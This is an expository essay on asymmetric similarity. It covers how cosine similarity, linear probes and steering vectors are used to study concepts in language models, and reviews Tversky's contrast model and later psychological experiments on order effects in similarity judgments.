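# Asymmetric Similarity in Language Model Representations and What It Means for Concept Probing

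## What do cosines, probes and steering vectors measure?

A similarity is asymmetric when its value depends on which of the two things comes first. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's judgments of similarity are asymmetric. Researchers use vectors (lists of numbers) to describe what large language models represent, and the usual way of comparing two vectors gives the same answer in either order. But many relations between concepts depend on order. For example, every dog is an animal, but most animals are not dogs. A researcher who compares "dog" with "animal" using a measure that ignores order may miss this, even if the model has learned it.

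Interpretability research tries to find out what an AI model represents and how it computes its output. Much of this work relies on three methods that give different kinds of evidence: cosines between vectors, small classifiers called probes, and steering, which means changing a model's internal numbers while it writes.

### From tokens to activations

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" is a likely next token and "of" is an unlikely one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To generate text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

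Since the network works only with numbers, it first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that stands for a word, a text or a concept. The token "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about ponds as in one about loans. The network's layers then modify this vector. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, may have a dozen layers or close to a hundred. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every position in the text. An attention step adds information from other tokens, and a feedforward step, a small network that processes each position separately, adds its output. The vector at a given layer is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers so far have added. This vector, for one token at one layer, is an activation (many papers call it a hidden state), and it typically has several thousand entries. After the last layer, the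 model converts the activation at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

The model itself can compare two vectors in an order-dependent way, through attention. For each token, it forms a weighted sum of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. To get the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in the 2025 draft of their textbook, it multiplies the current token's vector by one learned matrix, which gives a "query". It multiplies the vector of each token in that range by another matrix, which gives a "key", and then scores how well the query and key match. Because the two matrices differ, swapping the two tokens being compared generally changes the score.

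Most language models also process text strictly from left to right. In "dog, animal", the activation at "animal" can carry information about "dog", but the activation at "dog" cannot carry information about "animal", which has not yet appeared. In "animal, dog", the reverse is true.

### Dot product, length and cosine

To compare two vectors a and b with the same number of entries, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the dot product:

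a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

The length of a vector, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose "dog" has the vector (2, 1, 2) and "animal" has the vector (1, 2, 2). Their dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.

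Cosine divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths because the dot product grows with the size of the entries. Jurafsky and Martin point out that in simple embeddings made from word counts, frequent words have longer vectors and so get high dot products just because they are frequent. If the vector for "animal" doubles to (2, 4, 4), its dot product with "dog" doubles to 16, but the cosine stays at 8/9. Cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

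The cosine also doesn't depend on the order of the two vectors. Each term in the sum is a product, and 2×1 equals 1×2, so the cosine of "animal" with "dog" is again 8/9. A measure that gives the same value when its two inputs are swapped is symmetric. This symmetry holds for a fixed pair of vectors. A researcher who takes activations from the text "dog, animal" and then from "animal, dog" has two pairs of vectors, and their cosines may well differ because the model computed different activations for each text.

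The meaning of a high cosine depends on how the vectors were built. Jurafsky and Martin give an example where each word's vector records how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it in Wikipedia. "Digital" and "information" have a cosine of 0.996, while "cherry" and "information" have a cosine of 0.018. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the cosine is often a good but loose guide to meaning. The textbook distinguishes similarity, as between cat and dog, from relatedness, as between coffee and cup, which share almost no features but occur in the same events. Vectors built from a wide stretch of surrounding text tend to bring related words together, while vectors built from a narrow one tend to favour words of the same kind. An interpretability researcher can therefore conclude from a high cosine that the model represents two things as similar or closely related,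 but not how they are related. For example, "cat", "leash" and "animal" could all lie near "dog".

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the text. For example, to train a probe for the property "this text is about dogs", a researcher collects texts that are about dogs and texts that are not, runs each through the model, and records one activation per text, often the one at the last token after some chosen layer. Each activation h gets the label 1 if its text is about dogs and 0 otherwise. The probe is then trained to predict these labels from the activations, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

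A linear probe computes a score s = w · h + b from an activation h, where the vector w holds one weight for each entry of h and b is a constant. In logistic regression, the most common version, the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses this loss to train a probe that predicts whether a model is about to call an external tool, and counts a probability of 0.5 or more as a yes. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) also lists support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the two groups, as an option.

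The researcher then scores the probe on texts not used in training, because a probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred training examples can fit those examples perfectly and still be useless. Accuracy is the share of these held-out texts that the probe classifies correctly, and it means little without the chance level. Guessing gets 50% when half of the texts are about dogs, but even a probe that always answers no gets 90% when only a tenth are.

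For this reason many papers report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three dog texts score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and two non-dog texts score 0.5 and −1.0. The dog text scores higher in five of the six pairs of a dog text and a non-dog text, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 whatever the mix of positive and negative examples, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

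A researcher can conclude from an accurate probe that the activations contain information about the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses that information. A probe for dogs may have picked up something that appears alongside dogs in the texts, such as leashes. *Line of Sight* (2025), which examines models that take in images as well as text, warns that linear probes often find features with no causal role in the model, and uses steering for that reason.

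### Concept vectors and steering

A concept vector needs no training at all. The researcher averages the activations on texts about the concept, averages those on other texts, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on dog texts) − (mean activation on other texts)

A concept's vector depends on which "other texts" are used for comparison. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) subtracts the mean over texts that lack the concept or oppose it. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) subtracts the average over all the concepts under study, which removes a large component that the vectors would otherwise share. Some researchers use contrastive pairs, such as the same question followed by two opposite answers. A vector for "dog" computed against "cat" may therefore have a quite different cosine with "animal" than one computed against everything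 else.

A concept vector, like the weights of a probe, gives a direction, and its dot product with an activation gives a score. The two directions can differ. Suppose activations have just two entries, and both are higher by 1 on average for dog texts than for other texts, so the concept vector is (1, 1). Suppose also that the entries vary independently within each group, with a variance of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. A good detector should rely less on the noisier first entry. In this case, Fisher's discriminant, a classical formula for the weighted sum that best separates two groups, divides each average difference by that entry's variance and gives (1/4, 1). Its cosine with the concept vector is about 0.86. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses a regularized version of this formula to build a family of directions between the two.

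Steering puts such a vector back into the model. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + αv

and lets the later layers compute from the altered activation. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Papers differ in the details. Gangloff adds the vector at every position and scales it to the median length of the activations at that layer. Sadeghi and Becker scale it to the length of the activation at hand and begin at the last token of the prompt. A strength of 1 in one paper may therefore be a much harder push than a strength of 1 in another.

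Researchers judge the effect of steering by comparing text from the steered model with text from the same model without steering. They may count mentions of dogs, use a second model to rate which text is more about dogs, or measure how the probability of a given answer shifts. They use random directions of the same size as a control, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs the output. Sadeghi and Becker also measure how much steering shifts the next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, and they compare directions only when this side effect is equal.

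Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a mathematical argument for using the difference of means. They prove that, of all single vectors that could be added to the negative activation in every contrastive pair, the mean difference minimizes the average squared distance to the paired positive activations. Because the theorem only covers distances between activations, it does not guarantee that the model will write what the researcher wants.

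When steering along a direction succeeds, researchers conclude that the direction has a causal effect on what the model writes, and usually also that the model represents the concept along it. The second conclusion is more open to dispute. Gangloff traces it to an intuition about people, that understanding a concept means being able to use it. A reading direction is one along which a researcher can detect a concept, and a writing direction is one along which a push makes the model express it. Gangloff objects that a concept's reading and writing directions need not overlap much.

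### Five things called asymmetry

The word "asymmetry" covers several claims about dog and animal that are easy to run together.

One kind of asymmetry appears in judgments, when a person or a model gives one rating for how similar a dog is to an animal and a different rating for how similar an animal is to a dog. This asymmetry is in the answers, and the wording of the questions may partly cause it.

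Another kind of asymmetry is in the relation itself. "Is a kind of" is a directed relation because it holds from dog to animal but not from animal to dog, regardless of how people answer. "Is a sibling of", by contrast, always holds both ways. Linguists call the more general word, animal, the hypernym and the more specific one, dog, the hyponym.

Conditional probabilities can also be asymmetric. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, 50 mention dogs, 200 mention animals and 40 mention both. The probability that a text mentions animals if it mentions dogs is 40/50, or 0.8, while the probability that it mentions dogs if it mentions animals is 40/200, or 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the ratio between these probabilities always equals the ratio between the words' frequencies, here four to one. Any two words that occur together and differ in frequency therefore show this asymmetry, including "dog" and "leash",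 although neither is a kind of the other.

Recall can also be asymmetric. The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to recall A when given B. For example, a model trained on "The oldest dog in the village is Bruno" may fail to recall the description when given the name. This fact is a better test than a pair like "dog" and "animal" because it has one right answer in each direction. A model may complete "A dog is an" with "animal" and yet fail to produce "dog" when the prompt starts from "animal", but that failure would prove little, since "cat" and "horse" are equally good answers.

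The remaining sense of asymmetry is between detecting a concept with a vector and producing it with the same vector, rather than between two concepts such as dog and animal. A direction may separate texts about dogs from other texts almost perfectly, yet adding it to the activations may not make the model write about dogs.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. The sentence about Bruno states an identity, which holds in both directions, so a model that recalls it in only one direction has an asymmetry in recall that the relation itself lacks. A model could also correctly represent that all dogs are animals but not all animals are dogs, and still rate their similarity the same in both orders. And if a vector for "dog" can be used to detect text about dogs but not to make the model write about them, a researcher has learned something about that vector, but not whether the model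 represents dogs as animals.

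## Do people judge similarity asymmetrically?

In the 1970s, most theories of similarity treated objects as points in a space, with more similar objects closer together. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that people's similarity judgments do not behave like distances, mainly because the order of a comparison affects them. Later experiments support a small order effect that appears only under some conditions, and most explanations of it treat the underlying similarity as symmetric.

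### The contrast model

A distance δ must satisfy three axioms. Minimality means that every object is at distance 0 from itself and no closer to any other object. Symmetry means that δ(a, b) = δ(b, a). The triangle inequality, δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c), means that the distance from a to c through b is never shorter than the direct distance.

Tversky doubted all three axioms. The chance that people call two identical stimuli "same" varies with the stimulus, which should not happen if every object is equally close to itself. He challenged the triangle inequality with an example based on William James: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He admitted that such examples do not refute the axiom. He was firmer about symmetry, which he called "apparently false". People say that a son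 resembles his father or that an ellipse is like a circle, and seldom the reverse. Cosine similarity is symmetric, and it gives every vector a similarity of 1 to itself.

Tversky replaced points with sets of features. Let A be the set of features that a person attributes to a, and B the set for b. His contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here A∩B is the set of features that a and b share, A−B is the set that only a has, and B−A is the set that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, which depends on factors such as familiarity, frequency and intensity. The weights θ, α and β are never negative and can change with the task. Tversky proved that if a person's ordering of pairs by similarity satisfies five conditions, some choice of f and the weights reproduces that ordering. One condition is that similarity rises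 when two objects gain shared features or lose unshared ones.

In the sentence "a is similar to b", a is the subject and b is the referent. Tversky assumed that people attend more to the subject, so that its own features count for more and α is greater than β. He called this the focusing hypothesis. Subtracting one order from the other gives

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) [f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

If α is greater than β, the difference is positive whenever b's distinctive features are more salient than a's. The less salient item, a, is then more similar to b than b is to a.

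Suppose someone thinks of 4 features that North Korea and China share, 1 that only North Korea has and 8 that only China has, all equally salient. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

S(North Korea, China) = 4 − 0.8×1 − 0.2×8 = 1.6

S(China, North Korea) = 4 − 0.8×8 − 0.2×1 = −2.6

China's eight extra features lower the similarity score a little when China is the referent and a lot when it is the subject. If the question is how similar the two countries are to each other, neither is the subject, so Tversky expects α and β to be equal. With both weights at 0.5, the score is −0.5 in either order.

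These counts are invented, and real ones are hard to get. *On the similarity of features* objects that people pick out features by judging similarity, so no list of features exists independently of the context. Still, Tversky showed that listed features predict similarity ratings to some extent. He had 40 people list features of 12 vehicles and another 48 rate how similar the vehicles were. Counts of common and distinctive features had a multiple correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, which rose to 0.87 when he took into account how many people had mentioned each feature.

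He also proposed a ratio model, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

S(a, b) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)]

The same numbers give a similarity of 4/6.4, or about 0.63, for North Korea to China and 4/10.6, or about 0.38, for the reverse. With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula gives the share of a's features that b also has, which is 4/5 for North Korea to China and 4/12 for the reverse. This share has the same form as a conditional probability. Engineers have since built neural networks on Tversky's formula.

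In both models, the asymmetry depends on salience, not on the direction of a relation. If people think dogs have every feature of animals in general, plus others, the contrast model makes animals more similar to dogs than dogs are to animals, even though dogs are a kind of animal and not the reverse.

### Countries, figures and letters

Tversky and his colleague Itamar Gati tested the prediction on 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico or Belgium and Luxembourg. One group of 69 Israeli students chose between two sentences for each pair. For all 21 pairs, most preferred the sentence with the less prominent country as its subject. For example, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse.

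The effect on ratings was much weaker. Two groups of 77 people rated the similarity of the same pairs of countries from 1 to 20, with the countries in opposite orders. *Studies of Similarity*, a 1978 chapter by Tversky and Gati, reports that ratings averaged 0.42 points higher when the prominent country came second. The similarity of China to North Korea averaged 13.13 and the similarity of North Korea to China about 14.2, one of the larger gaps. The difference was reversed for Japan and the Philippines, which averaged 12.37 when Japan came first and about 11.9 when it came second. The overall difference was statistically significant (t = 2.99, p < .01), but with 154 people, that t value implies that 0.42 points was only about a quarter of the standard deviation of people's individual scores.

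When two smaller groups of 23 rated how different the countries were, the asymmetry reversed, as the model predicts. Ratings were 0.63 points higher when people judged how different the prominent country was from the other one than when they judged the reverse. In 16 pairs of geometric figures, one figure was either better formed or more complex than the other, and similarity ratings were 0.56 points higher when that figure was the referent.

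Tversky also reports an experiment without ratings. He and Yoav Cohen flashed two block letters for about a millisecond each to 32 people, who knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. They pressed a key to indicate whether the two letters were identical. They mistook a letter for a standard that contained it, such as F for E, in 17.1% of cases, and made the reverse mistake, such as E for F, in 12.4%. Older data on Morse code show a similar asymmetry between short and long signals, but they support Tversky's account less well because the task didn't mark either signal as the subject, and Tversky inferred from the results themselves that it was the first one.

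Other psychologists found the rating effect hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, expected to extend it to new materials. In their first experiment, 84 American students rated pairs of animals and countries, including five of Tversky's country pairs, and each student saw a pair in only one order. The order made no reliable difference, even when the students were asked about similarity in a specified respect, such as size. A second experiment, with 261 students and 30 mixed pairs such as zebra and skunk, again found no asymmetry in the ratings. A small difference appeared only when each person rated both orders, one straight after the other. It went in the predicted direction for 9 of 12 pairs, a proportion similar to the 15 of 21 in Tversky's data.

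| Similarity ratings | Scale | Average gain when the prominent item comes second | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati, countries | 1–20 | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Tversky and Gati, figures | 1–20 | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries rated without other kinds of pair mixed in | 1–9 | 0.09 (not significant) | 1.1% |
| Aguilar and Medin, 30 mixed pairs, ratings only | 1–9 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.8% |
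| Aguilar and Medin, both orders rated by the same person | 1–9 | 0.25 | 3.1% |

One weakness of the successful version is that people who have just rated how similar a skunk is to a zebra may guess that their answer should differ when they rate how similar a zebra is to a skunk. Aguilar and Medin also repeated a 1996 experiment by Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal, who had found a small asymmetry between familiar and unfamiliar countries. Aguilar and Medin found a difference of less than a tenth of a point, which was not reliable. There seem to be few other direct replications. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one for Tversky's paper, but it tested a different claim, about context.

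Part of Tversky's mechanism did appear in the second experiment. People who both rated similarity and listed features gave more distinctive features for the subject of a comparison than for the referent, an average of 57.1 against 51.1 per pair. This fits the focusing hypothesis, but the difference did not carry over to the similarity ratings. Either the extra attention to the subject has little effect on the ratings, or something else offsets it.

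### Reference points and sentences

Tversky describes experiments that Eleanor Rosch published in 1975 on what she called reference points. These are prototypes, such as pure red, a vertical line or a round number, and people see other colours, lines and numbers in relation to them. Rosch's participants preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". In another task, she fixed one item at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place a second item at a distance that felt right. They placed it closer when the fixed item was the reference point. Tversky assumed that reference points are more salient and took these results as support for his own account, which also predicts asymmetries between two items that are not prototypes.

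The two accounts disagree about statements of difference. If people prefer whichever order makes a statement truer, as the contrast model suggests, they should say that North Korea is similar to China but that China is different from North Korea. If they prefer to put the reference point second, they should also say that North Korea is different from China. Bowdle and Medin (2001), in *Reference-point Reasoning and Comparison Asymmetries*, gave 32 such comparisons to 40 students, who marked their preference on a six-point scale where a score above 3.5 meant they preferred the reference point second. The average was 4.77 for "similar to" and 4.03 for "different from", so on average students preferred the reference point second in both kinds of statement.

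That result supports reference points as an explanation of which sentence people choose, but the evidence from ratings is less clear. Bowdle and Medin suggest that comparing an unfamiliar item with a reference point makes the item seem more like the reference point, which raises the similarity rating. If so, similarity ratings should be more asymmetric than difference ratings, whereas the contrast model predicts the opposite. Tversky and Gati found a smaller average asymmetry for similarity (0.42 points) than for difference (0.63), but when Aguilar and Medin had the same people rate both orders, the asymmetry was larger for similarity (0.25) than for difference (0.18). A second experiment by Bowdle and Medin also failed to confirm the contrast model's predictions.

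A more basic objection is that the asymmetry may come from sentence structure rather than from how people judge similarity. Gleitman and colleagues (1996), in *Similar, and similar concepts*, reproduced it with 20 words that most people would call symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". If x equals y then y equals x, so an effect of noun order with "equal" cannot show that equality is asymmetric. By the same reasoning, such an effect with "similar" is weak evidence that similarity is asymmetric. They argue that English grammar makes the subject of such a sentence the figure, the thing the speaker wants to place, and the other noun the ground, the landmark it is placed against. Readers assigned these roles even to nonsense nouns, which had no known meaning to guide them.

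This is strong evidence about sentences, and it fits the large effect on which sentence people choose. Tversky had already made directional wording a condition for asymmetry, so the dispute is about whether the wording changes the weight of features or just the roles of the nouns. The letter experiment is harder to explain by grammar alone, because participants did not read a sentence about similarity on each trial. But it did make one letter the standard, which may have had a similar effect.

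### Item bias and density

Asymmetric data can also come from a symmetric similarity combined with properties of the individual items. For example, "leopard" makes people think of "tiger" more often than the reverse. The two animals may be equally similar in both directions, while "tiger" is the more common word and comes to mind more easily. Eric Holman proposed a general model of this kind in 1979, and Robert Nosofsky reviewed it in 1991. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, gives it as

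p(i, j) = F[s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j)]

The observed similarity of i to j, p(i, j), is some increasing function F of a symmetric similarity s, a bias r for the first item and a bias c for the second.

Tversky's contrast model fits this form if the salience of a set is the sum of the salience of its features. In that case f(A−B) equals f(A) − f(A∩B), and the model becomes

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

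The first term is the same in both orders, and each of the other terms depends on only one item. In the worked example, North Korea has 5 features in all and China has 12. The similarity is therefore 8 − 0.8×5 − 0.2×12 = 1.6 in one order and 8 − 0.8×12 − 0.2×5 = −2.6 in the other, as before. Similarity ratings therefore cannot show that the contrast model is right and the bias model wrong.

Both models also rule out cycles. If a is more similar to b than b is to a, and b is more similar to c than c is to b, then c cannot be more similar to a than a is to c, because both models give each item a fixed place in a single ranking. A cycle in people's ratings would be evidence against both. According to Johannesson, Nosofsky described some asymmetries that item biases cannot capture.

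Johannesson's version gives each item one number, its prominence, and multiplies the symmetric similarity by the second item's prominence divided by the first's. Six people, five of them his colleagues, rated all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. The model's average error was 0.043, compared with 0.154 for a purely symmetric model. Having extra numbers to adjust should improve the fit, and six people is a small sample, but across seven data sets the model did at least as well as versions with two biases per item. It is still hard to say what makes an item prominent. When eight people rated colours running from magenta through pure red to orange, pure red was not the most prominent, although Rosch's account suggests it should be.

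Carol Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that the relevant property of an item is how crowded its surroundings are. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, writes her distance-density model as

d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + αD(x) + βD(y)

where d is an ordinary symmetric distance and D(x) measures how many other items lie near x. The idea is that people make finer distinctions in crowded regions. With α greater than β, an item from a crowded region seems further from an isolated one than the isolated one seems from it.

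Krumhansl's evidence came from reanalysing older data, in which density was correlated with other properties. In one set of digit data, density had a 0.77 correlation with the number of shared features. Corter therefore varied density directly. In his first experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses. Everyone saw the same nine ellipses, plus three more that were clustered around one target ellipse for half of the students and around a different target for the rest. The clustering should have made the target seem less similar to the other ellipses, but the small difference he found was in the opposite direction and not significant.

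Two further rating experiments and two on telling shapes apart also showed no effect of density. Density did matter in a sixth experiment, in which people had to name the letter they were shown. They answered with a given letter less often when the set contained others like it, whichever letter Corter had shown. He concluded that density affects the choice of response, not similarity. People saw his sets of similar items for only one session, so the result does not show what happens with concepts they have known for years, but it leaves little support for density as a cause of asymmetric ratings.

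### From judgments to representations

The best-supported finding is that people prefer one order of words when comparing two items. Their similarity ratings are asymmetric only when the question gives the items different roles and the items differ in prominence. Even then, the difference is usually no more than about 3% of the scale, and often there is none. Tversky and Gati called the effects "relatively small" and thought a symmetric measure could be a good first approximation, just as a surveyor can use plane geometry on a round earth.

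None of this requires an asymmetric mental representation. In the contrast model, a person has one set of features for China and another for North Korea. The order of the countries matters only when the person compares the two sets and gives one more weight. In Bowdle and Medin's account, a representation can change, but only as a result of the comparison. Researchers have since asked language models about the same country pairs. An asymmetric answer could come from how the model represents the two countries, or only from how it turns the question into a number.

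## What does a symmetric measure lose?

Research on people shows that a symmetric representation can produce asymmetric similarity judgments. The reverse can also happen with vectors, because a symmetric measure can hide a difference that the vectors contain.

### One number for both orders

Suppose a researcher counts x as a kind of y whenever cos(x, y) is above some threshold. Since cos(dog, animal) equals cos(animal, dog), the rule either accepts both "a dog is a kind of animal" and "an animal is a kind of dog" or rejects both. Changing the threshold doesn't help, and neither does a more complicated rule, such as accepting only cosines between 0.6 and 0.8, because the cosine is still the same in both orders. If a test presents every hypernym pair in both orders and asks whether the first word is a kind of the second, any such rule gets exactly one of the two right, so its accuracy is 50%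 however good the vectors are.

The same is true of Euclidean distance, the dot product and every other symmetric measure. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) makes this point with the same two words, and concludes that a model encodes a hierarchy only if it represents the direction of the relation as well as the relatedness of the words. Cosine can still help detect relatedness. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016), which compares many ways to find hypernyms from word counts, includes cosine and two other symmetric measures because a word tends to be similar to its hypernym. These measures can find candidate pairs, but another method has to determine which word in each pair is the hypernym.

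Cosine may not even distinguish one relation from another. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) compares the embeddings of dictionary definitions. The median cosine is 0.84 for words with opposite meanings, 0.82 for a word and its hypernym, and 0.81 for a whole and its part. A cosine of 0.82 between two definitions is therefore weak evidence for any one of these relations over the others.

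### What vector length can hold

Cosine also discards the lengths of the two vectors, and a model could store generality there. Suppose "dog" has the vector (4, 2, 4) and "animal" has (1, 2, 2). Their lengths are 6 and 3, but their cosine is still 8/9. The dot product keeps the lengths but multiplies them together, so it is still the same in both orders. To get a direction, one has to compare the lengths, for example by subtracting one from the other. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) tests a score of this kind:

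cos(a, b) × (‖a‖₁ − ‖b‖₁)

Here ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries, another way to measure length. The sums are 10 for "dog" and 5 for "animal", so the score is 8/9 × (10 − 5), or about 4.4, from dog to animal and about −4.4 from animal to dog.

There is some evidence that word vectors do store something like generality in their length. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector by learning to predict the words around it. They measured how informative a word w is by

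KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

where p(w′|w) is the probability of finding the word w′ near w, p(w′) is its probability in the text as a whole, and the sum runs over all words w′. KL(w) is 0 if w tells a reader nothing about its neighbours. It was 0.04 for "the" and 10.31 for "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings. Oyama and colleagues showed mathematically that the squared length of a word's vector, after a suitable shift and rescaling, is approximately twice KL(w). Even without that adjustment, a straight line fitted to the more frequent words explained 83% of the variance. Since "munchkin", a breed of cat, narrows down its context more than "cat" does, its vector should be longer.

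Word frequency complicates this because general words tend to be common, and picking the more frequent word in a pair as the hypernym is hard to outperform. Oyama and colleagues cite an earlier test in which KL(w) reached 80% precision but did not outperform frequency, and they correct their own measures for frequency.

The relation between vector length and generality also varies with the kind of embedding. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* (2017) uses embeddings in which a hypernym, the more general word, should have a larger value than its hyponym in every entry, and therefore a longer vector. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023), the vectors of hypernyms and hyponyms differed markedly in length when learned from artificial text based on WordNet, a database of word relations, but not when learned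 from text that reflected which words share a theme.

Even a method designed to store generality in an embedding's length may fail to do so. Some models that link images and text place their embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which general concepts are supposed to lie near the centre and specific ones further out. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) checked whether the specific item in each pair lay further out than the general one more often than in randomly re-matched pairs. Specific captions may lie further out simply because they contain more words, and the re-matched pairs control for this. The paper did not detect the expected hierarchy, although it could not rule out that distance from the centre depends only on an item's level in the hierarchy.

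Oyama and colleagues extend their result to the last-layer activations of language models, where the adjusted length tracks how far the model's next-token probabilities differ from their average. An activation could be long because the next token is almost certain, as after "So long and thanks for", so its length doesn't necessarily show how general a concept is.

### Asymmetric answers from symmetric numbers

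Symmetric similarities can also produce asymmetric answers. A softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Take three vectors of length 1:

a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6), c = (0.6, 0.8)

The dot product of a and b is 0.8 in both orders. That of a and c is 0.6, and that of b and c is 0.96. Now start from one item and choose between the other two:

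P(b|a) = e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.6) ≈ 0.55

P(a|b) = e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.96) ≈ 0.46

The numerators are equal, but the probabilities differ because c competes more strongly with a as an answer to b than with b as an answer to a.

Dividing symmetric counts by a total that varies from item to item can make them asymmetric. In an example from *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (Mehta, 2025), "river" occurs 4 times with "bank" and 5 times with "flooded", while "bank" occurs 3 times with "flooded". These counts are symmetric, but "bank" makes up 4/9 (0.44) of the total for "river", while "river" makes up 4/7 (0.57) of the total for "bank".

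Psychologists used this idea to defend the view that words are points in a space. In free association, people see a cue word and give the first word that comes to mind. They often answer "stork" with "baby" but rarely answer "baby" with "stork". Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2011), in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics*, divided the cosine between the cue and the answer by the sum of the cosines between the cue and its nearest words. In one of their models, "baby" was the 22nd nearest word to "stork", while "stork" was the 9,279th nearest to "baby". They took 38,740 pairs in which one direction was more than ten times as likely as the other and tested whether this ratio predicted the more likely direction. With two of three sets of similarities, it did so about as well as a topic model, which represents words by probabilities rather than points. It did no better than chance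 with the third set, which came from latent semantic analysis. The answer word's frequency alone did about as well as the two successful versions, so these data are weak evidence that the spatial structure matters.

*Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation* (Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths, 2017) applied a softmax over the whole vocabulary to the dot products of word vectors. For 7,096 word pairs that people had produced in both directions, it compared the model's ratio P(b|a)/P(a|b) with the ratio in people's answers. Cosine would always give a ratio of 1. The softmax was tested with vectors from GloVe, a method based on counts of words that occur together. Their rank correlation with people's asymmetries was 0.32 when trained on 8 million words of school reading and 0.48 when trained on 6 billion tokens. For word2vec, the correlation was never above 0.20. A topic model trained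 only on the school reading reached 0.49. The softmax therefore recovers part of the human pattern, but how much depends on the vectors.

The asymmetry that a softmax adds is also of a limited kind. Write Z(a) for the total in the denominator when a is the starting point. Since the numerators cancel,

P(b|a) / P(a|b) = Z(b) / Z(a)

In the example, this is 4.84/4.05, or about 1.2. The ratio depends on one number for each item, as in the item-bias models of human similarity, so it also rules out cycles. (*Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) uses the logarithm of such a ratio, which is 0 for a symmetric pair.) If "animal" has a larger total than "dog", the softmax gives the step from dog to animal a higher probability than the reverse step. The same would happen with any other word that has a larger total than "dog", however the two are related. An asymmetry in these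 probabilities is therefore not evidence that the vectors represent "is a kind of".

Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, object that people can compare two things without going through the rest of their vocabulary. They instead represent each country as a set of 50 vectors, one per descriptive phrase written by ChatGPT. To get the distance from X to Y, they find the nearest vector in Y for each vector in X and take the largest of these distances. If every vector for "dog" were also a vector for "animal", the distance from dog to animal would be 0, and the distance from animal to dog could be large. (Their paper reverses this example, which does not follow from their formula.) They tested the method on ratings of 334 ordered pairs of countries by 198 people, and it matched the asymmetries in the ratings better than the softmax did.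 However, the fit depended on how they prompted ChatGPT, and each pair had only about 11 ratings.

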